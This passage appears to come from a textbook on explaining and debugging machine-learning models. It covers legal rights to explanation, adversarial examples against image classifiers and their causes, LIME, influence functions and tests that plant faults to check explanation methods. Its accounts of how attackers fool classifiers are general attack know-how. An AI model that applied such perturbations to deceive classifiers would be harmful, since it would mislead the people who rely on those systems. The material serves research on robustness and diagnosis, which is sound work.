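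This is a counterfactual explanation, and Huang and Grote's cases show that it may serve the Court's purpose badly, because a firm could choose a change that reveals nothing wrong. The judgment contains two partial safeguards: the explanation must let the person understand which of her data the firm used, and a separate part of Article 15 lets her check that those data are correct. Huang and Grote recommend the second as the remedy for Aisha. Neither safeguard gives a person the right to test changes she chooses herself. The judgment also doesn't require the change to be one the person can make, so a firm must give her reasons but doesn't have to give her advice.

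Firms often object that an explanation would reveal trade secrets. The Court held that a firm must then give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. It therefore found that an Austrian rule that normally denied access when it would compromise a trade secret was incompatible with the GDPR.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)*, gives people a further right to explanation. It applies to decisions based on the output of most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, including systems for assessing creditworthiness. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and she must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask the organization using the system to explain the system's role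 and the main elements of the decision, but here too the organization does not have to give her advice. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 does not require the decision to be fully automated, so it can cover a decision by a loan officer who relies on a score.

It is uncertain whether anyone can use the right in Article 86 before 2 December 2027. The article falls under the Act's general start date, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives as 2 August 2026. But the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk until 2 December 2027, without amending Article 86. For systems already in use by that date, the Act's rules on high-risk systems generally apply only if the design later changes significantly, so a lender that keeps its old model may not have to give this explanation.

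Regulation B, under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders in the United States to give specific, principal reasons for refusing credit, whether or not they used AI or automation. A lender may not just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or did not meet its internal standards. In practice, lenders usually list up to four reasons, such as card balances that are too high relative to the credit limits. The list suggests where an applicant could improve, but it is not yet advice, because the lender doesn't have to say how much lower the balances should be. The list also has a weakness as evidence for contesting a refusal, the same one that Huang and Grote see in any account of the main reasons. A 10-point penalty for race could decide the outcome without being among the four largest factors.

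## When a misclassification caused by a tiny change is a fault

An applicant who contests a refusal has to find evidence that the model made a mistake, but anyone with access to an image classifier can produce mistakes on demand. Weld and Bansal reproduce a case in which Goodfellow and colleagues added a faint pattern to a photograph of a panda. The two pictures look identical to a person, but the classifier's label changed from "panda" to "gibbon". The altered picture is an adversarial example, an input that someone has changed slightly to make the model misclassify it.

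The label "gibbon" is plainly wrong. Before choosing a repair, a developer also has to decide what is wrong with the classifier, which is harder.

### How tiny changes add up

Suppose a linear classifier multiplies the brightness of each of 1,000 pixels by a weight, adds the results, and returns "panda" if the total is above zero. Brightness ranges from 0 to 1, every weight is either 0.1 or −0.1, and a photograph scores +0.5. An attacker darkens every pixel with a positive weight by 0.01 and brightens every pixel with a negative weight by 0.01. Each change lowers the score by only 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, but all 1,000 together lower it by 1.0, to −0.5, so the classifier no longer returns "panda".

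Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out. They would typically move the score by about √1,000 × 0.001, or 0.03, so ordinary camera noise would not change the label. A classifier can therefore do very well on ordinary test images and still fail whenever someone chooses the direction of each change. The loan rule has only two features, so imperceptible changes to them could not move its score far.

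A standard attack, projected gradient descent, calculates how the network's error depends on each pixel and moves every pixel a little in the direction that increases the error. If the picture has changed by more than a set limit, the attack pulls it back to the limit, then repeats the process. A deep network is not linear, but it often behaves almost linearly over short distances, and Goodfellow and colleagues proposed in 2015 that networks are vulnerable because of this near-linearity. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) points out that less linear classifiers are no harder to fool, so near-linearity can't be the full explanation. It also doesn't explain why training produces weights that an attacker can exploit.

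### The same search with a different aim

The attacker's search is nearly the same as the search for a counterfactual explanation. *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2020) expresses both as a single optimization problem. Wachter and colleagues had already called an adversarial example "a counterfactual by a different name". *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) gives conditions under which popular methods for the two tasks are equivalent, and upper limits on how far apart their solutions can be.

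Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, accept that counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are formally equivalent, but argue that they differ in what the inputs mean. An applicant understands "income" and can act on a change to it, but she learns nothing from a list of 1,000 brightness changes, even if the list is just as true of the model.

Freiesleben disagrees, and asks us to imagine a perfect image classifier, which gives the right label to every image that has one. A search that starts from a handwritten 3 can still find a similar image that the classifier labels 9, so counterfactuals exist. But this classifier is never wrong, so there are no adversarial examples. The two therefore can't be the same thing, since only an adversarial example requires the model's output to be wrong.

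Freiesleben adds a smaller difference, in how close the changed input must be to the original. A counterfactual has to be the closest input that gets the other output, because a more distant one may include changes that contributed nothing. For example, it would be true to tell the refused applicant that she would have got the loan as a man with an income of 70, but this would wrongly suggest that her sex mattered. An adversarial example only has to be close enough for the attacker's purpose. Attackers may even prefer a larger change, since it is more likely to fool other models too.

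The same search can give useful advice about loan forms but find mistakes about photographs. Freiesleben explains this by noting that an image has so many pixels that the training images cover only a tiny part of the possible ones, and that images of different classes lie far apart. A picture very close to a panda that gets another label is therefore probably unlike anything in the training data, and the classifier is unreliable on such pictures. Loan forms have fewer features, which depend on each other in simpler ways, and many search methods keep to plausible values. However, the attacker's calculation doesn't check that the new label is wrong. Attackers assume it is, usually safely, because a change too small to notice doesn't turn a picture of a panda into a picture of a gibbon.

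We can test Freiesleben's distinction on a case where that assumption fails. Suppose half of all readers take a scrawled digit for a 3 and half take it for a 9. The classifier labels it 3 but labels a slightly brighter version 9, even though readers are just as split on that version. On Freiesleben's definition, the brighter version isn't an adversarial example, because it has no true label and so can't be misclassified. It can still be a counterfactual. This seems right, since neither answer is a mistake. But a post office could reasonably complain if its machine sent two indistinguishable envelopes to different towns. The definition doesn't cover inconsistent answers, which some users need protection from as well as wrong ones.

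The applicant whose sister pays her phone bills is a harder case. The new payment record is accurate, and the lender may have recommended it in good faith. If she later defaults, the approval was wrong, and the change to her form was both a counterfactual and an adversarial example. Nobody can know when she applies whether she will default. Freiesleben suggests a causal test that would help here, which counts a change as adversarial if it alters the prediction through something that has no causal bearing on the true answer. Her sister's payments fit this description well. Freiesleben doubts that the test would work for photographs, because a single pixel may be too small a unit for a causal model.

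### Meaningless response or hidden evidence

A developer who knows that "gibbon" is wrong still doesn't know where the fault is. The network's response to the faint pattern may be an accident of its particular numbers that has nothing to do with gibbons. Or the pattern may really be more common in photographs of gibbons, though too faint for people to notice, and the network learned to use it. In that case, the attacker has taken a pattern that is normally evidence of a gibbon and added it to a photograph of something else.

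Ilyas and colleagues argue that forged evidence accounts for much of the problem. They call a pattern that can be forged a "non-robust feature". "Pattern" is clearer than "feature" here, because they mean any quantity calculated from an image, such as how furry it looks, rather than the brightness of one pixel.

Their definition multiplies the pattern's value in each image by the image's label, which is +1 for pandas and −1 for gibbons, and averages the results. If the average is positive, the pattern is useful for prediction. The pattern is also robust if the average stays positive after an attacker has made the worst allowed change to every image. If the linear score above averages +0.5 for pandas and −0.5 for gibbons, the average product is 0.5, so the pattern is useful. But the attacker can move every score by 1.0 in the harmful direction, which lowers the average to −0.5, so the pattern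 is not robust. A pattern that averaged +3 for pandas and −3 for gibbons would be robust if the attacker could move its values by at most 1.0, because the average product would still be at least 2.

### Training on labels that look wrong

To find out whether attacks exploit real patterns, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which only the attacker's changes could teach a classifier anything correct. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and proceeded as follows:

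1. They trained an ordinary classifier on the original photographs.
2. For each training photograph, they picked a target class, either at random or by a fixed rule that moved every class to the next one on the list.
3. They altered the photograph slightly so that the classifier gave it the target label. The limit on the total change was equivalent to about 0.009 per colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1.
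4. They stored the altered photograph with the target class as its label. A picture that anyone would call a dog might now have the label "cat".

They then trained a new classifier from scratch on this set and tested it on ordinary photographs with their correct labels. A person who learned the ten classes from such a set would learn nonsense, but when the target classes were random, the new classifier was still right 63.3% of the time, compared with 95.3% after training on the original set and 10% for guessing. On a version of the larger ImageNet collection with nine broad classes, accuracy was 87.9%, compared with 96.6% after training on the original images.

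The fixed rule gave lower accuracy but stronger evidence. Under that rule, the visible patterns of each class are always paired with the same wrong label, so a classifier that relied on them would be wrong about nearly every test photograph. The new classifier was still right about 43.7% of them on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on ImageNet. The attacker's changes must therefore contain patterns that distinguish real dogs from real cats.

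The same idea explains why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another. Networks trained on similar photographs learn similar faint patterns, so imitating one pattern can fool them all. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training five types of network on the relabelled set. The types that learned most from it were also fooled most often by the original network's adversarial examples.

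Two of the replies published in the online journal *Distill* concern how far the conclusion applies. Gabriel Goh pointed out that the alterations might also slightly change visible patterns, and a classifier could learn from those. He found that this effect gave a little accuracy on the randomly relabelled set, but it can't explain the result for the fixed rule, where visible patterns mislead the classifier. Preetum Nakkiran built adversarial examples designed not to fool other networks, and a classifier trained on them did not learn to recognize ordinary photographs. So some adversarial examples are accidents of one network. Ilyas and colleagues accept this. Their title suggests a broader conclusion, but they claim only that useful faint patterns are enough to keep networks vulnerable unless training discourages their use.

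In *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning* (2020), the philosopher Cameron Buckner raised the further possibility that a predictive pattern is an artefact of how the network processes images, not a property of the animals in the photographs. Lens flare is a comparable artefact of cameras. It isn't part of the scene, but someone who understands cameras can use it to work out where the sun was. On this view, to judge whether a pattern that predicts well deserves our trust, we need to know how it arises, and hence when it will stop working.

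### Sorting individual attacks

If both diagnoses are sometimes right, a developer needs a way to tell which one applies to a given picture. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) propose one in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. They train four more networks the same way as the original but from different random starts, then compare the four networks' average output for the original picture and the altered one. If the output changes about as much as it would between ordinary photographs of the two classes, the attack has altered a pattern that all the networks learned from the data. If it hardly changes, the attack has exploited a weakness specific to the original network, which Crawford and colleagues call an adversarial bug.

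They checked this against a second sign of a real pattern, which is that it survives random changes to the image. During training, they had randomly flipped, cropped, slightly rotated and recoloured the photographs, which should teach a network to rely on patterns that survive these changes. When they made the same kinds of changes to successful adversarial examples from an ordinary attack, 95.1% kept the attacker's label. Of those built to fool only one network, 85.7% went back to the correct label.

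The mix of bugs and changes to shared patterns depends on how much the attacker may change the input. With very small changes, a sizeable share of successful attacks on ordinary networks were bugs, while above a certain size most altered shared patterns. This supports Ilyas and colleagues' view for larger attacks and Nakkiran's for many of the smallest. Crawford and colleagues regard the two kinds of attack as ends of a continuous scale. They warn that the test may not work for types of network whose performance varies a lot between training runs.

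### Networks that store too much in too little space

Two recent papers look for the cause in how networks store information. The activity in one layer of a network is a list of numbers, and an internal feature is a direction in the space those numbers describe. A layer with 20 numbers can have at most 20 directions at right angles to each other. If the network stores 100 internal features there, some of their directions must overlap, which is called superposition. Activating one internal feature then slightly activates others.

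This interference is usually harmless because an ordinary image activates few internal features at a time, but an attacker can activate many at once. Suppose 100 internal features each overlap with the "gibbon" direction by 0.1, and the attacker raises each by 0.05. The reading for "gibbon" then goes up by 100 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5. This is the same arithmetic as for the pixels, applied to features inside the network.

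Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the idea on toy networks that compress 100 inputs into 20 numbers and then reconstruct them. The more often the inputs were zero, the more features the networks packed in and the more vulnerable they became, apart from one dip. Conversely, adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked inputs to make it less vulnerable, reduced the overlap between features. In one comparison, the network trained without it had about twice as much interference between features.

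Their evidence from a real image classifier, ResNet18, is weaker. Nobody can yet set the amount of superposition in such a network, so Gorton and Lewis could only check whether robust versions had less of it. As an indirect measure, they trained sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a model's internal activity as a few active features, and found that these reproduced the activity of robust networks more accurately. This result fits both their hypothesis and the 2019 account, because a network that had stopped using faint patterns would also have less to store and be easier to reproduce. They also found that an attack raised the average number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351, which is expected if attacks work by activating many features at once.

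*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) used a toy task in which the true class could be calculated after any change. When the network had as many internal dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. With fewer dimensions, attacks succeeded, and the geometry of the overlaps between features predicted their direction. The attacks scored between 0.92 and 0.97 on a scale where 0 means no relation to the predicted direction and 1 means an exact match.

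They then narrowed the last internal layer of image classifiers and measured how well the overlaps predicted an attack's side effects on classes other than the original and the target. With ten classes, the correlation was 0.89 in two dimensions but only 0.16 in ten. The two-dimensional network classified only 58.7% of ordinary photographs correctly, compared with 89.3% for the ten-dimensional one, so the prediction worked best in a network too inaccurate to be useful. But increasing weight decay, a commonly used penalty on large weights, had a similar effect on an unrestricted network. It reduced the number of dimensions the network effectively used from 29 to 6 and raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, but not that it is the cause in every vulnerable network.

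This work also complicates the test that Crawford and colleagues propose. In the toy task, attacks made for one network fooled another only 5% of the time when the networks had arranged their internal features differently, but 98% of the time when correlations in the training data forced them into almost the same arrangement. An attack that fools all four extra networks may therefore exploit a shared arrangement rather than a pattern that really distinguishes gibbons from pandas. Gorton and Lewis also reinterpret the relabelling experiment, suggesting that the new classifier learned from the altered photographs because they activated overlapping combinations of useful internal features. If they are right, one attack can exploit both interference and useful information, so a bug and a real pattern are not always mutually exclusive explanations.

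### Choosing a repair

More photographs may well help, and would be the remedy if the only cause were too little data. Ilyas and colleagues discuss a theoretical model by Schmidt and colleagues in which one example is enough to learn an accurate classifier, while a robust one needs a number of examples that grows with the square root of the number of input values. But if the network relies on faint patterns that really predict the class, further ordinary photographs will contain the same patterns and won't train the network to ignore them.

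When a misclassification comes from an accident of one network, a developer can change how the network is trained. Crawford and colleagues find that sharpness-aware minimization protects specifically against such adversarial bugs. This method looks for parameter values at which small changes would not raise the error much. It would help less against an attack that imitates a real pattern.

Adversarial training works against both. At each step, it finds a harmful small change to every training photograph, then adjusts the network to give the changed photograph its correct label. Faint patterns that the attacker can reverse no longer reliably indicate the label, so the network learns to depend on them less. Ilyas and colleagues also tried to remove such patterns from the data. They altered unrelated photographs until a robust network's last internal layer responded to them as it did to the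 real training photographs, then trained an ordinary network on the altered photographs. The table gives the share of CIFAR-10 test photographs that each network classified correctly. The larger attack could change a photograph twice as much as the smaller one.

| Training | No attack | Smaller attack | Larger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
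| Ordinary, on filtered photographs | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |

Filtering the data helped, which is evidence that part of the fault lies in the data, but it does not replace adversarial training. When Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment with an attack that could change each pixel value by up to 8 of its 255 steps, the network trained on filtered photographs was right only 2.0% of the time. They showed that the filtered photographs still contain non-robust patterns, which they say explains the failure. Adversarial training classified 61.6% of photographs correctly against the same attack, so it still got more than a third wrong, more than a decade after researchers first described the problem.

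If superposition causes these misclassifications, giving the network more internal dimensions or penalizing large weights less might reduce them. Gorton and Lewis expect any such repair to have a drawback, because overlapping directions let a small network do what would otherwise take a much larger one.

Adversarial training also changes what the developer requires of a network. Ordinary training requires only correct labels on ordinary photographs, and a network that uses faint but genuine patterns has met that requirement. If users also need the label to stay the same under invisible changes, the specification is at fault, and someone has to specify which changes should make no difference. The size limit in adversarial training is one way to do this. It does not guarantee protection against larger changes, and Crawford and colleagues found that the protection broke down once attackers could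 change enough to alter the patterns that robust networks use.

Sometimes it is best to leave the model as it is. A laboratory that sorts its own microscope images may face no attackers, and adversarial training, which lowered ordinary accuracy by 4.4 percentage points in the table, could make its results worse. The laboratory would still have to check that the patterns the model uses also work with a new camera or a different image format.

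Ilyas and colleagues argue that as long as a network relies on patterns people can't perceive, no explanation of its outputs can be both faithful to the network and meaningful to a person. A heat map that highlighted only a panda's ears and eye patches would look convincing, but it would leave out the imperceptible patterns that an attacker manipulated to cause the misclassification.

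## Tracing faults to training data and misleading input features

Recolouring the shovel showed that its yellow colour led the classifier to label a dragonfly "banana", but not why yellow had that effect. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) sorts faults by whether they enter through the training data, the model, or the input at the time of use. Training data can have either wrong labels or misleading pictures, which makes four kinds of fault in all. The last column of the table gives an explanation that should, in principle, reveal each kind.

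| Fault | How it could produce "banana" | Explanation that might reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | Someone labelled photographs of yellow tools "banana" | A list of the training examples that most affected the output |
| Spurious feature | Bananas were almost the only yellow things in the training photographs | A heat map that highlights the shovel and not the insect |
| Error in training or weights | A programming error reset part of the network to random numbers | A heat map that differs from the one the network produced before the error |
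| Unsuitable input | The classifier learned from studio photographs, and this one shows a garden | A heat map unlike those for ordinary photographs |

A spurious feature predicts the label in the training data but is irrelevant to the task. Ordinary testing often misses it because the test images usually come from the same source as the training images and contain the same feature. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) cites a network for detecting hip fractures that relied on the type of scanner used for the X-ray. Such a network can score well at the hospital that supplied the data but fail at another.

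### Highlighting parts of a picture

LIME, an attribution tool that works with any classifier, shows which parts of a picture support a given label. A network may be too complicated to summarize as a whole, but Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, reasoned that a much simpler model can imitate it for inputs close to the one in question. This simpler model is called a local surrogate. For a picture, LIME builds it as follows:

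1. It divides the picture into patches of similar neighbouring pixels.
2. It makes many copies with randomly chosen patches greyed out, and runs the classifier on each copy.
3. It gives each copy a weight, which is larger the more the copy resembles the original.
4. It fits a linear model that assigns a number to each of a few patches, such as ten. The numbers for the visible patches, plus a constant, should add up to roughly the classifier's output.
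5. It displays the patches with positive numbers and greys out the rest.

The fourth step minimizes the sum, over all the copies, of weight × (classifier's output − surrogate's output)². Suppose a picture has only two patches, a dog and some snow. The classifier's output for "wolf" is 0.9 for the whole picture, 0.8 with the dog greyed out, 0.2 with the snow greyed out, and 0.1 with both greyed out. A surrogate that starts from a constant of 0.1 and adds 0.7 for the snow and 0.1 for the dog matches all four outputs. LIME would therefore attribute the label "wolf" mostly to the snow.

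A surrogate can only explain a label in terms of patches of the picture. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a classifier that labels sepia photographs "retro". No selection of patches explains this label, because the tint covers the whole picture. The surrogate may also fit badly if the classifier is far from linear even near the original picture, although LIME can measure how badly.

To test whether such explanations help people notice a fault, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They chose 20 training pictures in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 other pictures, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise.

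The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one course in machine learning. They first saw ten pictures with the classifier's labels, which were right for all but two, a husky on snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it told the animals apart, then answered again after seeing LIME's explanations of those labels. The number who trusted it fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow or the background rose from 12 to 25.

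This result is encouraging, but the task was easy, mainly because the spurious feature, snow, was plainly visible in the pictures the students examined. Both mistakes suggested that the model relied on snow, and nearly half the students had suspected this without any explanation. The study also had no comparison group that looked at the pictures again without explanations, so looking longer may account for part of the improvement.

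In a second experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues also repaired a model. They used a well-known collection of online posts to train a classifier that separates posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It classified 94% of test posts correctly, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which comes from the posts' headers. That word appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were about atheism. On a new set of web pages on the same subjects, the classifier's accuracy was only 57.3%. After the researchers removed many such words and retrained it, accuracy fell to 88.6% on the original test posts but rose to 69.0% on the web pages, so a developer who compared only the test scores would have chosen the classifier that was less accurate on the web pages.

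Ribeiro and colleagues then asked online workers with no expertise in machine learning to read LIME's explanations of ten posts and mark words that seemed irrelevant. The researchers retrained the classifier without those words. After three rounds, which took about 11 minutes of work in total, the classifiers did much better on the web pages, which the workers had never seen. The workers could recognize the fault from the explanations partly because the classifier's features were words, and anyone can judge whether "Posting" has anything to do with atheism.

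### Sorting thousands of heat maps

A developer can't look at a heat map for every picture in a large collection, and one who looks at only a few may miss the ones that matter. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2019) used a program to sort the heat maps first. The title refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unintended cues from its questioner.

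Their method starts from the output score and works backwards through the model, dividing the score at each stage among the values that contributed to it, until every pixel has a share. It does this for all the pictures of one class, shrinks the resulting heat maps to a common size, and groups similar ones. A person then has to look at only a few from each group.

Lapuschkin and colleagues applied this method to an older type of image classifier than today's neural networks. Some of the groups for "horse" made sense, such as one where the heat maps highlighted a horse and rider. In others, the heat maps highlighted a strip along the edge of the picture, where a photographer had put a copyright tag. About a fifth of the horse pictures in the collection had this tag. When the researchers removed the tag from one of these pictures, the classifier no longer labeled it "horse", and when they pasted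 the tag onto a picture of a car, it labeled that picture "horse".

The researchers formed a hypothesis from the heat maps and confirmed it by changing the pictures. They did not need to suspect the tag beforehand, which is the method's main advantage over inspecting single pictures. But the tag was present in the pictures they analysed, easy to recognize, and always in about the same place. Grouping heat maps by where they are brightest would work less well for a feature spread over the whole picture.

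### Which training examples were responsible

Training-data attribution estimates which training examples made a model behave as it does, so it can help a developer find a wrong label in the training set. A heat map doesn't lead directly to the label because it describes the input. A developer could measure an example's effect by removing it, retraining the model and comparing the outputs, but doing this for each of a million examples would mean retraining a million times.

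Influence functions, which come from statistics, estimate the result without retraining. Koh and Liang (2017) adapted them to modern models in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*. They start from the loss, a number that measures how wrong the model is about one example. Training looks for the parameters, the model's adjustable numbers, that make the average loss on the training examples as small as possible. If a developer removed the training example z, the loss on a test example would change by approximately

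(1/n) × ∇L(test)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × ∇L(z)

Here n is the number of training examples. ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on z, a list of how fast that loss rises as each parameter increases, and ∇L(test) is the same list for the test example. H, the Hessian, is a table of how the gradient of the average training loss changes as the parameters change, and H⁻¹ is its inverse. ᵀ means we multiply the lists on either side entry by entry and add up the products.

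Read from right to left, the formula gives the effect of removing z step by step. ∇L(z) measures how strongly z was pulling on the parameters. Multiplying it by H⁻¹ and dividing by n gives how far the parameters would move without z. Multiplying by ∇L(test) converts this movement into a change in the loss on the test example. If the result is negative, the model would do better on the test example without z.

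Suppose a lender fills in missing savings with the average of 100 customer records. Every customer has savings of 20, but a clerk typed one as 120, so the average is 21. The refused applicant's real savings are 15, so the estimate is 6 too high. If the loss is half the squared error, it is 18, and H is 1. Each gradient is the estimate minus the applicant's true value or the record's typed value. For the mistyped record, the formula gives (1/100) × 6 × (21 − 120) = −5.94. Removing that record lowers the average to 20 and the loss to 12.5, a fall of 5.5. For any other record, the formula gives (1/100) × 6 × (21 − 20) = +0.06, so the mistyped record is easy to spot.

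A developer can also look for wrong labels without a test example, by calculating each training example's influence on its own loss. This influence is (1/100) × 99 × 99, or about 98, for the mistyped record and 0.01 for each of the others. A wrongly labelled example tends to have a high influence score because the rest of the data does not lead the model to predict its label. Koh and Liang tested this by reversing a tenth of the labels in the training data for a spam filter. Checking the emails with the highest scores first uncovered the wrong labels sooner than checking them at random. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the cases where an explanation led to a practical improvement. It also lists a 2025 study by Agia and colleagues, who used influence functions to discard harmful demonstrations from a robot's training data. The robot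 then performed better than with earlier methods, although it learned from only 33% of the original data.

The formula is difficult to use for a large language model because H has a row and a column for every parameter. For a model with a billion parameters, H would have a billion billion entries. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse et al., 2023) approximated H with smaller blocks and applied the method to models with up to 52 billion parameters. The method still required a gradient for every candidate text, so the paper searched only part of the training data. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang et al., 2024) used a further approximation to search an 8-billion-parameter model's whole training set of more than 160 billion tokens (words or parts of words).

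The calculation is feasible, but its results are less reliable than the savings example suggests. The formula assumes that training has reached the lowest point of the loss and that there is only one such point. Neither assumption holds for a deep network, and Basu and colleagues (2021) found that the estimates were often wrong for deeper networks. Bae and colleagues (2022) argued that the estimates disagree with retraining partly because retraining from a different random start can change a network more than removing one example does. They showed that influence functions better estimate how the trained network would change if someone adjusted it to fit z less well while keeping it close to its present state. That estimate can still help a developer rank suspect training examples, but it doesn't establish what the model would have been like if z had never been in the data.

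Even a correct estimate of influence may not lead to the text a developer expects. Chang and colleagues looked for the sources of facts their model had learned. Their method was best at finding texts that affected the model's answer, but an ordinary keyword search was better at finding texts that stated the fact. Some influential texts only made a type of answer or a common name more likely. If a model gives a wrong date, for example, the most influential texts may not contain that date, and correcting or deleting them may not be the right fix.

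### Planting faults to test the explanations

In most case studies, researchers noticed a suspicious explanation and then confirmed the fault, so these studies don't show how often explanations miss faults. Measuring that requires models whose faults are already known. In their 2020 study, Adebayo and colleagues introduced the faults themselves and tested whether various feature attributions revealed them.

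Their network distinguished birds from dogs. They planted a spurious feature by placing every bird in the training set in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The network then distinguished skies from bamboo forests 97% of the time in images with no animals, so it had clearly learned the backgrounds. Most of the 15 attribution methods put much of their weight on the background. When they compared each heat map with one based on the background alone, the similarity scores ranged from 0.78 to 0.98, where 1 means identical pictures.

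For the second fault, they reversed 10% of the training labels. They then compared the heat maps for the mislabeled pictures with those from a network trained on the same pictures with the right labels. The heat maps were similar, with scores between 0.73 and 0.99, so a developer could not have told from a heat map that a label was wrong. This is understandable, because a network can use the part of a picture that shows the bird whether the label is "bird" or "dog".

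The other two faults were parameters reset to random values and inputs of a kind the network had not learned. Some attribution methods alter the backward calculation through the network so that the result doesn't depend on the later layers. They produce the same heat map when those layers are scrambled, so they can't reveal the error. For unfamiliar inputs, the heat maps sometimes looked like those from a network that had learned such pictures, so judging them by eye is risky. Heat maps were therefore dependable for only one of the four planted faults, the spurious background.

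Adebayo and colleagues also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. Participants saw pictures of dogs with the predicted breeds and heat maps from one of three methods, then rated how likely they were to recommend the classifier for sale, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The table gives the median ratings for three of the classifiers.

| Classifier | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
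|---|---|---|---|
| No planted fault | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Spurious background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Wrong training labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The participants most firmly rejected the classifier trained on wrong labels. Heat maps don't reveal that fault, and the participants said they had relied on the classifier's predictions. Most noticed that the heat maps for the classifier with the spurious background highlighted the wrong part of the picture, but some recommended that classifier anyway. With Integrated Gradients, its median rating matched that of the classifier with no planted fault. People can therefore notice a fault through an explanation and still not act on it.

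In both the husky study and the bird study, people could see the spurious feature in the pictures they examined. In 2022, Adebayo and colleagues studied what happens when a developer doesn't know what to look for. They planted three spurious features, each tied to one class: a hospital tag, a pattern of vertical stripes, and a blurred background. The tasks were estimating bone age from hand X-rays, assessing knee X-rays, and naming dog breeds.

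To make sure that a planted feature had worked, they added it to pictures that the network had assigned to other classes. If more than 85% of these pictures switched to the class tied to the feature, the network counted as relying on it. If fewer than 10% switched for any class and any of the three features, the network counted as normal. They then compared explanations of the two kinds of network in three situations:

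- If the developer knows about the tag, she can examine pictures that contain it. The attributions did highlight the tag and the stripes, but were less effective for the blur.
- If she doesn't know about it, she may examine only pictures without it. None of the methods reliably distinguished the faulty network from the normal one.
- If she shows a picture with the tag to a normal network, a good explanation should ignore the tag. Some attributions highlighted it anyway, which would have led her to report a fault that did not exist.

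The second result follows from how a heat map works. If a picture doesn't contain the tag, its heat map can't show that the network would respond to the tag. The developer has to come across a tagged picture, and if tags are rare, she could look at hundreds of heat maps without seeing a tag. Because of the third result, she should also test any suspicion directly by adding or removing the tag, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did.

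Two other types of explanation did little better. In concept activation, a person supplies examples of a concept, such as pictures with stripes, and the method measures how much the network's output depends on that concept. This can detect only concepts that someone has thought of. Training-point ranking uses the influence functions described above to list the most influential training examples. To confirm that a network relies on the tag, a developer has to request this list for a picture that contains the tag, so she also has to suspect the tag first.

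The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend the network. Participants saw either only the network's predictions or explanations from a feature attribution method, concept activation or training-point ranking. No type of explanation helped participants detect that a network relied on a spurious feature if they had not been told about this possibility. Among those who had been told, only concept activation helped, and only for visible features.

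The choice of attribution method makes some difference. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) reused the planted-background test and found that a smoothed and squared version of Integrated Gradients revealed the spurious feature better than the original did. But even a more accurate heat map can't highlight something that isn't in the picture, and in that situation a developer needs a list of possible causes.

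### Reading the data before training

Some recent work searches the training data of language models for possible causes of faults, using a model's internal features as the candidates. Language models first learn to predict text and then go through post-training, where developers shape how they respond. Much of post-training uses preference data, which pairs each prompt with a preferred response and a rejected one. Training makes the model more likely to give responses like the preferred ones. If those also happen to contain more bold type or more flattery, the model can learn that too, much as the horse classifier learned the copyright tag.

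Movva and colleagues (2025), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, used sparse autoencoders to describe what distinguishes preferred from rejected responses in several such datasets. In data from a website where the public votes on chatbot responses, they found that voters tended to prefer responses that complied over ones that refused, even when the content was toxic. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, also tested whether such descriptions predict what a model learns. They worked mainly with Dolci, a public collection of about 260,000 preference pairs, and proceeded as follows:

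1. They ran a sparse autoencoder over both responses in each pair, recorded which internal features were active, and grouped the features that tend to be active together.
2. They sorted the pairs by topic, according to the internal features present in either response, regardless of which response people preferred.
3. Within each topic, they calculated how much more often a group of internal features appeared in preferred responses than in rejected ones. They subtracted the same difference for the rest of the data, because preferred responses may be longer, for instance, and so contain more of everything.
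4. They kept only differences that had the same direction in both halves of the data.
5. A language model wrote a short description of each group, and people read examples to check it.

A second version of the method starts from types of prompts instead of topics in the responses, so it finds behaviour that appears only in particular situations.

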